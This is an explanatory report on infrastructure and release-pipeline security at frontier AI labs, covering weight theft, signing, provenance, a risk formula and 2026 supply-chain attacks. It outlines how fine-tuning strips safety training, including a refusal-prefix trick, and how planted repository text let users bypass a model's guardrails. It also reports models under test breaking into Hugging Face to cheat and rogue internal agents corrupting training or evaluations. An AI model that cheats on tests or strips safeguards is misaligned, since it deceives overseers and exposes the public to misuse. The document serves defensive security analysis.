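# Release-pipeline and infrastructure security at frontier AI labs, and what model safeguards leave uncovered

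## What a release pipeline is and what model safeguards act on

A frontier AI lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The core of its product is the model weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. The lab's release pipeline consists of the people, systems and approvals that carry code and models from development to users.

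Labs use two kinds of protection. Model-layer safeguards act on what a model says or does. They include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Infrastructure controls act on people, accounts, files and machines, and determine who can change, copy, publish or switch off a model and its software. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement of stricter rules for its model Claude Opus 4, makes much the same distinction between deployment measures against misuse and security controls against the theft of weights.

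A customer with a valid account might ask for help with a biological weapon over many conversations. Access rules and locked networks would not stop this customer, who has permission to use the model and has not stolen a password or altered a file. Only model-layer safeguards can stop the model from answering. Some of these safeguards cover more than a single reply. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the document on testing and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model) describes automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations.

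If a thief copies the weights and runs them on rented machines, the classifiers stay behind on the lab's servers. The refusals are trained into the weights, so they go with the copy, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that the thief can remove them. In a footnote to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic warns that further training would probably remove safeguards so easily that a model with public weights might never pass the company's misuse tests. Protecting against this kind of theft therefore requires controls that keep thieves from getting the weights.

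Some model-layer safeguards depend on infrastructure controls to keep running. A classifier, for example, is a program on a server, and infrastructure controls determine who can turn it off.

### Borrowing from ordinary software

Most infrastructure controls come from conventional software companies, and labs proposed adopting them early. Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under this design, no employee has standing access to critical machines. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time.

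In the post, Anthropic also called for the use of two existing software security standards. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a catalogue of practices from the US standards agency NIST. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a graded scheme for showing where a program came from and that nobody altered it on the way. Anthropic reasoned that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it", so the same standards would give each model a chain of custody back to its developer. It asked NIST to extend the SSDF to models and suggested that governments make both standards a condition of purchase. At the time, Anthropic was still putting its own recommendations into practice.

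In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in safeguards against insiders and keeping unreleased weights within OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The same month, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compared the voluntary commitments that leading labs had made in July with a stage-by-stage approach from cybersecurity. They found room for firmer commitments on review before deployment, and on monitoring and incident response after it.

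NIST published its extension a year after Anthropic's post, in response to an executive order. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a limit to the comparison with software. Engineers have good methods for tracking versions of source code and reproducing a program from it, but a model's final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and a lab cannot yet track everything that went into them. The guide excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, the stage at which users interact with the model.

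### One model, from data to user

Suppose a lab is building a new model called Larch, which begins as data and source code. The lab stores text from the public internet, private collections and synthetic data written by earlier models, along with the programs that will clean the data and run the training. Those programs have dependencies, which are outside software that they download and rely on. Many people, including strangers, can therefore change something at this stage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and users could then get past the model's guardrails.

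Source code is easier to guard than the open web. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a named team that owns each critical part. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* describes an incident in which a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency service, added a change that redirected currency to the contractor. Review by two people could have caught the change.

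The next stage is training, when the lab stores its training settings, the unfinished weights and usually some reward models, which score Larch's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Engineers, and automated jobs running with their permissions, can change all of these. The main guard is least privilege, which NIST's *least privilege* entry defines as restricting users, and the programs acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks need. For example, an engineer whose job is to speed up data loading gets no permission to edit a reward model. Booth and colleagues apply this rule to training pipelines and to model registries, the catalogues in which labs file their models, and add continuous monitoring of both.

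Outsiders and the lab itself will struggle to reconstruct later exactly what happened in training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the full state of the run at each step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Larch is now a file that an intruder can replace or copy. Replacement is easier to detect. The lab runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, according to NIST's entry for *message digest* (another name for a hash). The lab keeps the original hash where an intruder cannot edit it and recalculates the hash before each use. If the two match, the file has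 not changed.

A hash does not prevent copying. To guard against copying, a lab can require two-party authorization, meaning no one may carry out a sensitive action without a second person's approval. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, states a reason and waits for a second person to approve that request. The permission then expires. A hacker who has taken over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval. Anthropic's 2025 description of this control covers access to weights, a narrower scope than the "all systems" in its 2023 post. In NIST's guide, Booth and colleagues go further. They recommend allowing only indirect access to weights and suggest that labs consider removing human access altogether.

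The other defence against copying is network isolation. The lab separates the machines that hold weights from its office network and the internet, so that data can leave only through points it controls. In the extreme case, an air gap, there is no connection at all. Short of an air gap, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave, which slows theft because the weights file is so large. If Larch has one trillion weights and each takes two bytes, a full copy is two terabytes. A thief could send that out in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the lab much longer to detect the theft. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low rates only over time.

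When the lab has a promising checkpoint, evaluation staff test it for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and the lab stores the questions, scoring programs and results. The staff can alter any of these, as can an AI model that the lab uses for scoring. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records that tie each set of results to one checkpoint and to the data and settings behind it. Without such a record, a good score may have come from a different version of Larch.

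Someone then has to approve the release. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed the model's launch to add safety testing, after determining that its hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI later confirmed that rating and limited the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The lab stores the release decision, and anyone who can enter or edit it can release a model. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorize each release and a log to record who they were, what testing took place and how the model should behave. They also want an independent check that the model going live is the authorized checkpoint, because the approval offers no protection if a different file reaches the servers.

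Model weights need software to run, so the lab packages Larch with server programs and perhaps an app for users to install. The lab automates much of this work with a build system, which turns source code into a finished program, tests it and publishes it. Engineers often call this system CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. One change to the build system can affect every program it produces. In the SolarWinds case, another incident SLSA lists, attackers compromised a build platform and planted code that added malicious behaviour during each build.

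The lab then signs the package with a program that calculates the package's hash and transforms it with a private key, a secret number that only the lab should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this package and that nobody has changed it since. Signing does not keep the package secret, as one of the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry states. It also gives no assurance about earlier steps, so if an attacker alters the program before signing, the lab puts a valid signature on the altered version. This is one reason to also keep a provenance record, a signed statement of which source, build system and steps produced a file.

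Larch goes live with a serving configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes its answers: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), the classifiers, the routing of requests and the server software. The configuration can make a large difference. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Vetted partners who defend critical software get Mythos 5, and the general public gets Fable 5, which has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An engineer or deployment program with the wrong permissions could remove such safeguards without changing the weights. Labs can protect this stage by reviewing each change and, as Banerjee and Aarne propose, by regularly checking the running model against its reference hash.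 That hash covers only the weights, so the check would not detect a substituted system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such a prompt could carry the secret phrase that activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model.

At the end of the pipeline, the user receives Larch's answers and can change little beyond a prompt and some account settings. If the user installs the lab's app, their computer can also check the app's signature. This check matters even when the lab has built everything correctly. SLSA notes that at Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded directly. The lab also needs to be able to reverse a release, and Booth and colleagues advise developers to set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier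 version.

### Theft, tampering and the possible attackers

Security engineers distinguish a loss of confidentiality, or secrecy, from a loss of integrity. If someone steals a copy of Larch, the lab loses confidentiality, but the original still works as before and matches its hash. Tampering is a loss of integrity because the file no longer contains what the lab intended. Hashes and signatures reveal tampering but don't help against theft, while two-party authorization helps against both. A lab that discovers tampering can go back to a clean checkpoint, if it has one, but it can't recall a stolen copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would carry the risks of openly published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

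Besides weights, a thief may want the methods and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines this knowledge. It is held in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on, so securing the file that contains the weights does not protect it.

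Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals, who mostly want money, to prefer theft or extortion, since tampering with a model takes great skill and pays poorly. They consider states most likely to tamper, because states have the budgets, the patience and a military motive, such as planting a flaw in a rival's drones. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND built their scale of security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, around the strength of the attacker.

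Employees and contractors have an advantage over both groups because they already have accounts and know where monitoring is weak. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic claims protection only against "basic insiders", who have no access to the systems that process weights. The standard excludes anyone who has that access or can request it for a limited time, as well as state programs that specifically target the company. Two-party authorization should still make it harder for insiders with access to steal the weights. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

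AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and accounts of their own, also belong on the list. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a rogue agent inside a lab could corrupt training code, data or automated evaluators much as a rogue employee could. Least privilege and a second person's approval can restrain agents as they do engineers. But that second person now sometimes reviews with a model's help. By May 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine changes to its code.

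## Why a safety result depends on the pipeline behind it

Suppose the lab's evaluation staff test Larch, the imaginary model, and it refuses almost every request for help with a biological weapon. The staff have learned how one checkpoint behaved, with one set of safeguards, on the days of the test. The lab wants to make a larger claim, that the Larch in public use adds little danger to the world. That claim follows only if four more premises hold:

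1. The model that users reach is the one the staff tested.
2. Its safeguards are running.
3. Nobody is running an unguarded copy.
4. Nobody has altered the test evidence.

Relying on a safety test means assuming that the lab released the checkpoint it tested. If it released a different one, the results are for a model that nobody is using, however good the test is.

### Which part of the pipeline secures each premise

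To show that users reach the tested model, the lab needs signed records that tie the results to a checkpoint, a release approval that names the same checkpoint, and a check of what is on the live servers. The serving configuration has to match too, because the staff tested the model with its classifiers and system prompt. Testers sometimes use a different configuration on purpose. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes in Britain and the United States, compares a Chinese model with American ones. The institutes turned off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full hacking ability, and noted that the public versions have those safeguards on. Anyone who read the scores as a test of the public products would overestimate the danger.

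Whether safeguards are running depends on who can edit the serving configuration and whether every route to the model passes through the classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Making the classifiers more accurate would not have changed how those exchanges were handled.

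Controls on weights, such as two-party authorization and network isolation, keep anyone from running a copy without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes weight security in its plan against misuse. Outsiders can also reach a restricted model without copying its weights, as a small group reportedly did with Anthropic's unreleased Mythos (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*).

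The test evidence is safe if few people can edit the questions, scoring programs and results, and if the test machines are properly isolated. The isolation has to hold against the model as well as people, because OpenAI has reported that models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get secret information that would help them cheat.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence under each claim. One claim in the paper is that the safeguards tested are no stronger than the ones in public use. The evidence is that the two versions differ only in how often the developer fixes newly discovered holes, and that experts judge this difference does not make the safeguards look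 stronger in the test.

Clymer and colleagues also claim that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available. They support this in two short lines, citing the developer's policies for retesting and repair and judging that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That may be enough for the attackers they consider, novices with less than $30,000, but it does not cover an employee who turns off a classifier by mistake or a skilled thief who posts the weights where a novice can download them.

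### A formula for the risk

A simple formula shows how much these premises can matter. Take one serious attempt to get dangerous help from Larch, and let P be the chance that it ends in harm. Let q be the chance that the safeguards do not apply to the attempt, for example because someone has turned them off or copied the weights. Let m be the chance of harm when the safeguards apply, and u the chance when they do not. Then:

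P = (1 − q)m + qu

Attempts that encounter the safeguards contribute (1 − q)m, and attempts that avoid them contribute qu. Altered test evidence does not change q, but it may make the lab's estimate of m far too low.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | q | m | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.1% | 90% | 4.6% |
| Safeguards ten times better | 5% | 0.01% | 90% | 4.5% |
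| q halved | 2.5% | 0.1% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Very secure lab | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.19% |
| Very secure lab, safeguards ten times better | 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 0.10% |
| Very secure lab, q halved | 0.05% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.14% |

With the starting values, P is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 4.6%. Almost all of it comes from attempts that never reach the safeguards. A tenfold improvement in the safeguards therefore barely changes P, while halving q cuts it to about 2.3%. Better safeguards alone can't bring P below qu, which is 4.5% here.

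For the very secure lab, better safeguards instead help more than halving q. With these values of m and u, the two improvements help equally when q is about 0.2%. Better safeguards also help more if the unguarded model is not very dangerous. If q stays at 5% and m at 0.1%, this happens when u is below about 3.5%.

So the argument for putting infrastructure first depends on the real values of m and u, which a lab can try to estimate. For m, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer pay a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes and treats the safeguards as added time. A novice who needs r answers and can put Q requests a day to an unguarded model takes r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time it takes to get past them.

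Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice needs 40 answers and can get four a day without safeguards, so the project takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 50 days, the total is 60, and many novices will give up. If someone turns the safeguards off, E(r) is zero and the project takes ten days again. To turn these times into a risk, experts estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

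Tests with the safeguards off give some idea of u. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models without safeguards suppressing their abilities, to find an upper limit on the risk.

Nobody has measured q. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a skilled thief might leave no sign. On a late-2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast was a 65% chance that someone would steal or leak the weights of any frontier lab's model before 2030, but only six people had answered. Even a good forecast of that event would not give q for one lab or one attempt. Anthropic's figure of 133 million exchanges counts unguarded traffic, and nobody has said how many of them, if any, were serious attempts to cause harm.

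The formula also leaves out how failures are spread over time. A q of 5% could mean that one attempt in twenty finds a gap in the safeguards, or that there is a one-in-twenty chance of a leak, after which every attempt can use the leaked copy. P is the same in both cases, but the lab can close a gap. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards on a model that the developer still controls. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the developer's limit. They allowed the developer one month to respond by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. A lab can't restrict access to a copy on someone else's machines.

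### How cheaply retraining removes safeguards

The 90% value for u is invented and is based on the assumption that hardly any protection survives outside the lab. A stolen copy of the model keeps its trained refusals, but a thief can remove them by retraining it.

Retraining can undo a model's safety training quickly and for little money. The review *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. In the experiments for *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and retraining on harmful examples then took about three minutes.

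Training a model on harmless examples can also weaken its refusals. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" in front of 1,000 harmless answers and trained models on them. Models often begin a refusal with a phrase like this, and the training breaks the link between the phrase and the refusal that normally follows. Safety scores fell substantially across the 16 models in the study.

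Microsoft (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on a single prompt about fake news, which did not mention violence or illegal activity. The model then complied with more harmful requests in every category of the SorryBench benchmark. According to TechInformed, the researchers tested the method on fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion weights.

These models are small by frontier standards, and retraining a much larger one takes more hardware and skill. But the cost would have to be enormously higher to deter anyone. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a group that can steal such a model from a well-defended lab can probably pay for some retraining.

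A lab can still try to lower u by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, which leaves less for a thief to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. They also note that OpenAI retrained its own open models adversarially and reported that the models stayed below its high capability thresholds. In the invented example, cutting u from 90% to 9% would lower P from 4.6% to about 0.5%, a larger reduction than halving q would give.

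It is hard to know how far developers can go in keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, warns that users can put the missing knowledge back through a prompt or further training. Much of the knowledge also has good uses, since a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help much with vaccines.

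Retraining can also be a problem without any theft. Guo and colleagues' 16 models included closed ones from the Gemini and GPT families, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes an earlier case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the company's own fine-tuning service. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers screen customers' training data for harmful patterns, but a set of 1,000 harmless answers might well pass. The Forum's other suggestion, to compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning, looks more promising.

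### What secure infrastructure leaves unsolved

The table treats q and m as separate, but they are connected in a lab that uses its own models. Webull, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says that Claude writes a "large majority" of Anthropic's production code. If models write and review the code behind the classifiers and access rules, a model less inclined to tamper with those safeguards lowers q. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is about a risk of this sort, that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The table therefore understates the value of better alignment wherever the same training also makes a lab's internal agents safer.

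Infrastructure security also does not help when the model a lab intended to release behaves badly. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Users would have received the same model even with perfect signatures and access controls. In the formula, m is about equal to u in this case, so P is about equal to m whatever the value of q, and only a change to the model or its safeguards can reduce P.

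One lab's security also cannot control what other developers publish. In July 2026, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that today's frontier hacking abilities may soon be available without the safeguards that closed-model companies use. The warning was about models with public weights, which nobody would need to steal. A lab that protects its weights can still make a sound claim about the risk its own model adds, but the total risk may still rise.

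### Safeguards and security in separate documents

Labs often document model safeguards and infrastructure security separately. The Frontier Model Forum's report covers data filtering, refusal training, classifiers and rules about which users get access to what, but excludes "organizational security, risk governance, and safety culture." Anthropic's May 2025 report on its deployment safeguards for ASL-3, the company's stricter set of protections, has chapters on classifiers, monitoring and a bug bounty, but none on the security of model weights.

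Labs can reasonably separate work on safeguards from work on security, because training a classifier and defending a network take different skills. A test of a classifier can be good without covering security. Labs also have reason to publish less about their security, since the details could help an attacker. But a lab is mistaken if it concludes from safeguard tests alone that its model is safe in the world.

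The Forum's report briefly notes that some developers and outside researchers have begun to consider "the surrounding infrastructure security" when they estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, and it lists stronger infrastructure security as continuing work. Some of Anthropic's later documents go further. The Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026 covers catastrophic risks from the company's models and describes monitoring and weight security. A risk document from April 2026 assesses alignment in one chapter and monitoring and security in the next, then examines specific pathways to harm.

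## How software is built, signed and published

Most people use a frontier model through ordinary software, such as a desktop app or a coding tool. The build system that produces this software can let malicious outside code into a lab and internal files out. Both happened at leading labs in the spring of 2026.

### From source code to an installed app

When the lab behind Larch releases a new version of its desktop app, an engineer's approved change starts a workflow, a list of steps that the build system carries out on a temporary machine. Many projects use GitHub Actions, the build system of the code-hosting site GitHub. The steps are roughly these:

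1. **Fetch dependencies.** For programs in the language JavaScript, the machine downloads most of these from npm, a public registry of software packages. One package often brings in many others.
2. **Compile.** The machine translates the source code into the form that computers will run. For JavaScript, this usually means merging many files and shortening the names in them, which leaves code that people can barely read.
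3. **Test.** Automated tests try out the new program, and a failure should stop the release.
4. **Sign.** The lab's private key adds a signature to the program.
5. **Package.** The machine gathers the program and its supporting files into one download.
6. **Publish.** The machine uploads the package to a registry, app store or website, with a credential that proves it may publish under the lab's name.

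A malicious dependency can do harm before anyone opens the app. Many npm packages contain scripts that run during installation, with whatever permissions the machine has. If that machine holds the signing key or the publishing credential, the script may be able to copy it.

### Fixed versions and floating references

A workflow has to specify which version of each dependency to use. A fixed reference names one exact version, and the strictest kind uses a hash, so nobody can replace the contents without changing the reference. A floating reference uses a label such as "latest", which the dependency's publisher can move to a new version at any time. Workflows that use floating references get bug fixes automatically, but they also get malicious versions automatically.

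Someone has to keep updating fixed references, and a lab that falls behind will run old versions with known flaws. Fixing the version of one dependency also does not fix the versions of the packages it depends on, unless the project keeps a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package in use.

A waiting period is a compromise in which the build system ignores any version younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody else will discover a malicious one first. GitHub says that since July 2026 its update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes, which it still proposes immediately.

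### A malicious Axios release in OpenAI's signing workflow

Axios is a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. On March 31, 2026, two malicious versions appeared on npm and stayed up for about three hours. They contained a program that gives an outsider remote control of a computer. According to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, the library's lead maintainer blamed an elaborate deception by the North Korean group UNC1069.

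The Axios project had already set up short-lived credentials for publishing. With these, the npm registry recognizes the project's build system and gives it a token for that run only, so there is no lasting password to steal. But the project's workflow still contained a long-lived token, and the United Nations University (UNU) explains that npm uses the long-lived token when it receives both kinds. The attacker published with a long-lived token, without going through the build system.

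The first malicious version of Axios, 1.14.1, was tagged "latest". Datadog Security Labs noted that anyone who installed Axios during those hours without pinning a version therefore got the malicious release.

OpenAI's workflow for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 that day. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the root cause was a misconfigured workflow that used a floating tag instead of a specific hash and had no waiting period for new packages.

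The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the web browser Atlas and two versions of the coding tool Codex. A certificate links a signing key to a company's name. The workflow also had access to material for notarization, Apple's check on Mac apps distributed outside its App Store. Someone who stole all of this could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the code ran, when the certificate entered the job and the order of the job's steps. These reasons sound more like lucky timing than a deliberate safeguard. OpenAI still treated the certificate as stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, switched to a new certificate, published new builds of its Mac apps and worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate.

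OpenAI delayed full revocation until May 8 because it could have stopped users from installing or first opening genuine older apps. OpenAI reviewed past notarizations and found no unexpected ones. It reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also said that passwords and customers' API keys were not affected.

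A separate signing system would have protected the certificate better. In this design, the key stays on a machine that only signs. The build system sends it a finished program and gets back a signature. Malicious code in the build might still get one bad program signed, but it could not steal the key and sign others later. The signing system can also keep a log and require a second person's approval. A lab can sign model weights in the same way.

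Model safeguards could not have helped here, because the workflow downloaded and ran the code without calling a model. If the thief had succeeded, a fake ChatGPT app could have recorded everything users typed, however well the real model behaved.

### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

Provenance records trace a package back to its source and build system, which a signature alone cannot do. The SLSA scheme grades these records by how hard they are to fake. SLSA's *Build* lists four levels:

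| Level | What the project needs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| Build L2 | A record that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

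At L1, anyone can forge the record. At L2, forging it requires an attack on the build platform, though that may be easy. L2 also protects against impostor packages, because an attacker who registers a package with a similar name cannot produce a record that points to the real project's source. At L3, forging the record requires an exploit beyond the ability of most attackers.

At L2, a user has to trust every developer who can influence the project's build, while at L3 the user trusts the platform instead. On GitHub, a project currently reaches L3 by running its build through a shared workflow that its own developers did not write. SLSA (2026) notes that this shifts the trust to whoever controls that workflow.

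A provenance record only helps if someone checks it. VentureBeat reported that the malicious Axios versions had no provenance record and that npm had no mechanism to reject packages without one. The previous version, 1.14.0, had come from the project's usual build system, so a user who required a valid record from that system would have rejected 1.14.1. Six weeks later, another attack produced malicious packages that would have passed this check.

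### How a genuine build system published malware

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, the project's own build system published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how this happened.

An outsider proposed a change to the project's code, as anyone may do in open source. One of the project's automated checks ran the outsider's code, which nobody had approved, to measure how the change would affect the size of the packages. The check ran in a trusted setting that shared a cache with the project's release workflow. The outsider's code put altered files in this cache, which stores downloaded files to speed up later builds. The outsider then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, leaving little to notice.

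Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files and ran them. The malicious code took the run's short-lived publishing credential and used it to upload packages to npm. The project's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second legitimate change set off the same sequence.

Nobody had stolen a maintainer's password or a long-lived token. The packages even had valid provenance records, which correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines. A provenance record shows where and how a build took place, but not whether the maintainers meant to run the code in it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* also says that a record is only as trustworthy as the workflow that generated it.

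SLSA disputed some news reports that these records met Build L3, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which does not require isolation between builds. An L3 platform must stop one build from altering another's cache and must keep signing credentials out of reach of the build steps, so it would have blocked this attack. It would not have corrected the project's original mistake of running a stranger's code in a trusted setting. SLSA's levels do not cover that mistake, which can expose other credentials as well.

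Other checks could have helped without a better platform. Both malicious batches came from failed runs, and SLSA estimates that an alert for any package published from a failed run would have detected them within minutes. TanStack had no alert of its own and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after publication. It considered itself lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removal was also slow because npm does not let a project withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove the files.

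Independent rebuilding is a stronger but expensive check, in which another organization builds the same source on its own machines and compares the results. Those machines would not have the altered cache, so the two packages would differ. This works only when a project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file.

GitHub has since closed some of these gaps. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from changing a shared cache, and it made its standard download step block code from outsiders by default in the riskiest settings. npm, which GitHub runs, had introduced staged publishing in May. If a project opts in, its build system can still upload a package, but the package is not published until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. With staged publishing, TanStack's attacker would have needed a person's approval as well as the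 build system's credential. GitHub's description does not require the approver to be a different person from the one who started the release, so staged publishing is weaker than two-party authorization against an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's computer.

An AI reviewer might have spotted the malicious proposal, but the automated check ran the proposal's code before any human or AI had to review it.

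### The TanStack malware reaches OpenAI

Installing an affected package also ran the malware. The malware searched the computer for credentials and sent them to the attacker, according to OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026). If the victim maintained npm packages, the malware republished them with the same malicious code. It spread this way to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral.

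The TanStack attack also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI says the attacker took "limited credential material" and no other information or code.

The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products, and the post's Q&A adds Android. OpenAI does not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it describes the signing keys as "impacted". The attacker had come close to the company's signing keys for the second time in six weeks, this time through employees' own computers. A separate signing system would have helped here too, if nobody had kept another copy of the keys in a repository.

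OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted its workflows for deploying code. It again brought in an outside forensics firm and re-signed its apps. Mac users had until June 12 to update. The company found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data, compromised production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no malware signed with its certificates. It based that finding partly on another review of notarizations, which can help detect malicious Mac apps but would not reveal a Windows program signed with a stolen key.

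After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to roll out waiting periods for new packages and software to check where packages came from, but the two devices that downloaded the malware did not have the new settings yet. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. The waiting period probably would have, since an outsider identified the malware within half an hour. A provenance check alone might well have let the packages through, because their provenance records were valid.

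This malware stole credentials from laptops and repositories, so better safeguards on ChatGPT would have made no difference.

### Shared software around AI models

The same attacks can reach a lab's customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, depends on Axios. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) warned that anyone who installed or updated the tool during the three-hour Axios attack might also have received the malicious library.

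Some shared software sits between users and models. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Attackers hijacked it in March 2026. Such software can handle prompts, answers and the secret keys that give access to paid models, so a malicious version could copy all three, or change an answer after it has passed the lab's classifiers. The model's refusals would not protect the keys, and the lab might see nothing unusual in the requests that reached it.

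### Claude Code's source map

On the day of the Axios attack, Anthropic accidentally included a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm. A source map is a debugging file that links compressed code back to the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on March 31 and posted about it. Outsiders used it to obtain about 512,000 lines of internal source code in some 1,900 files.

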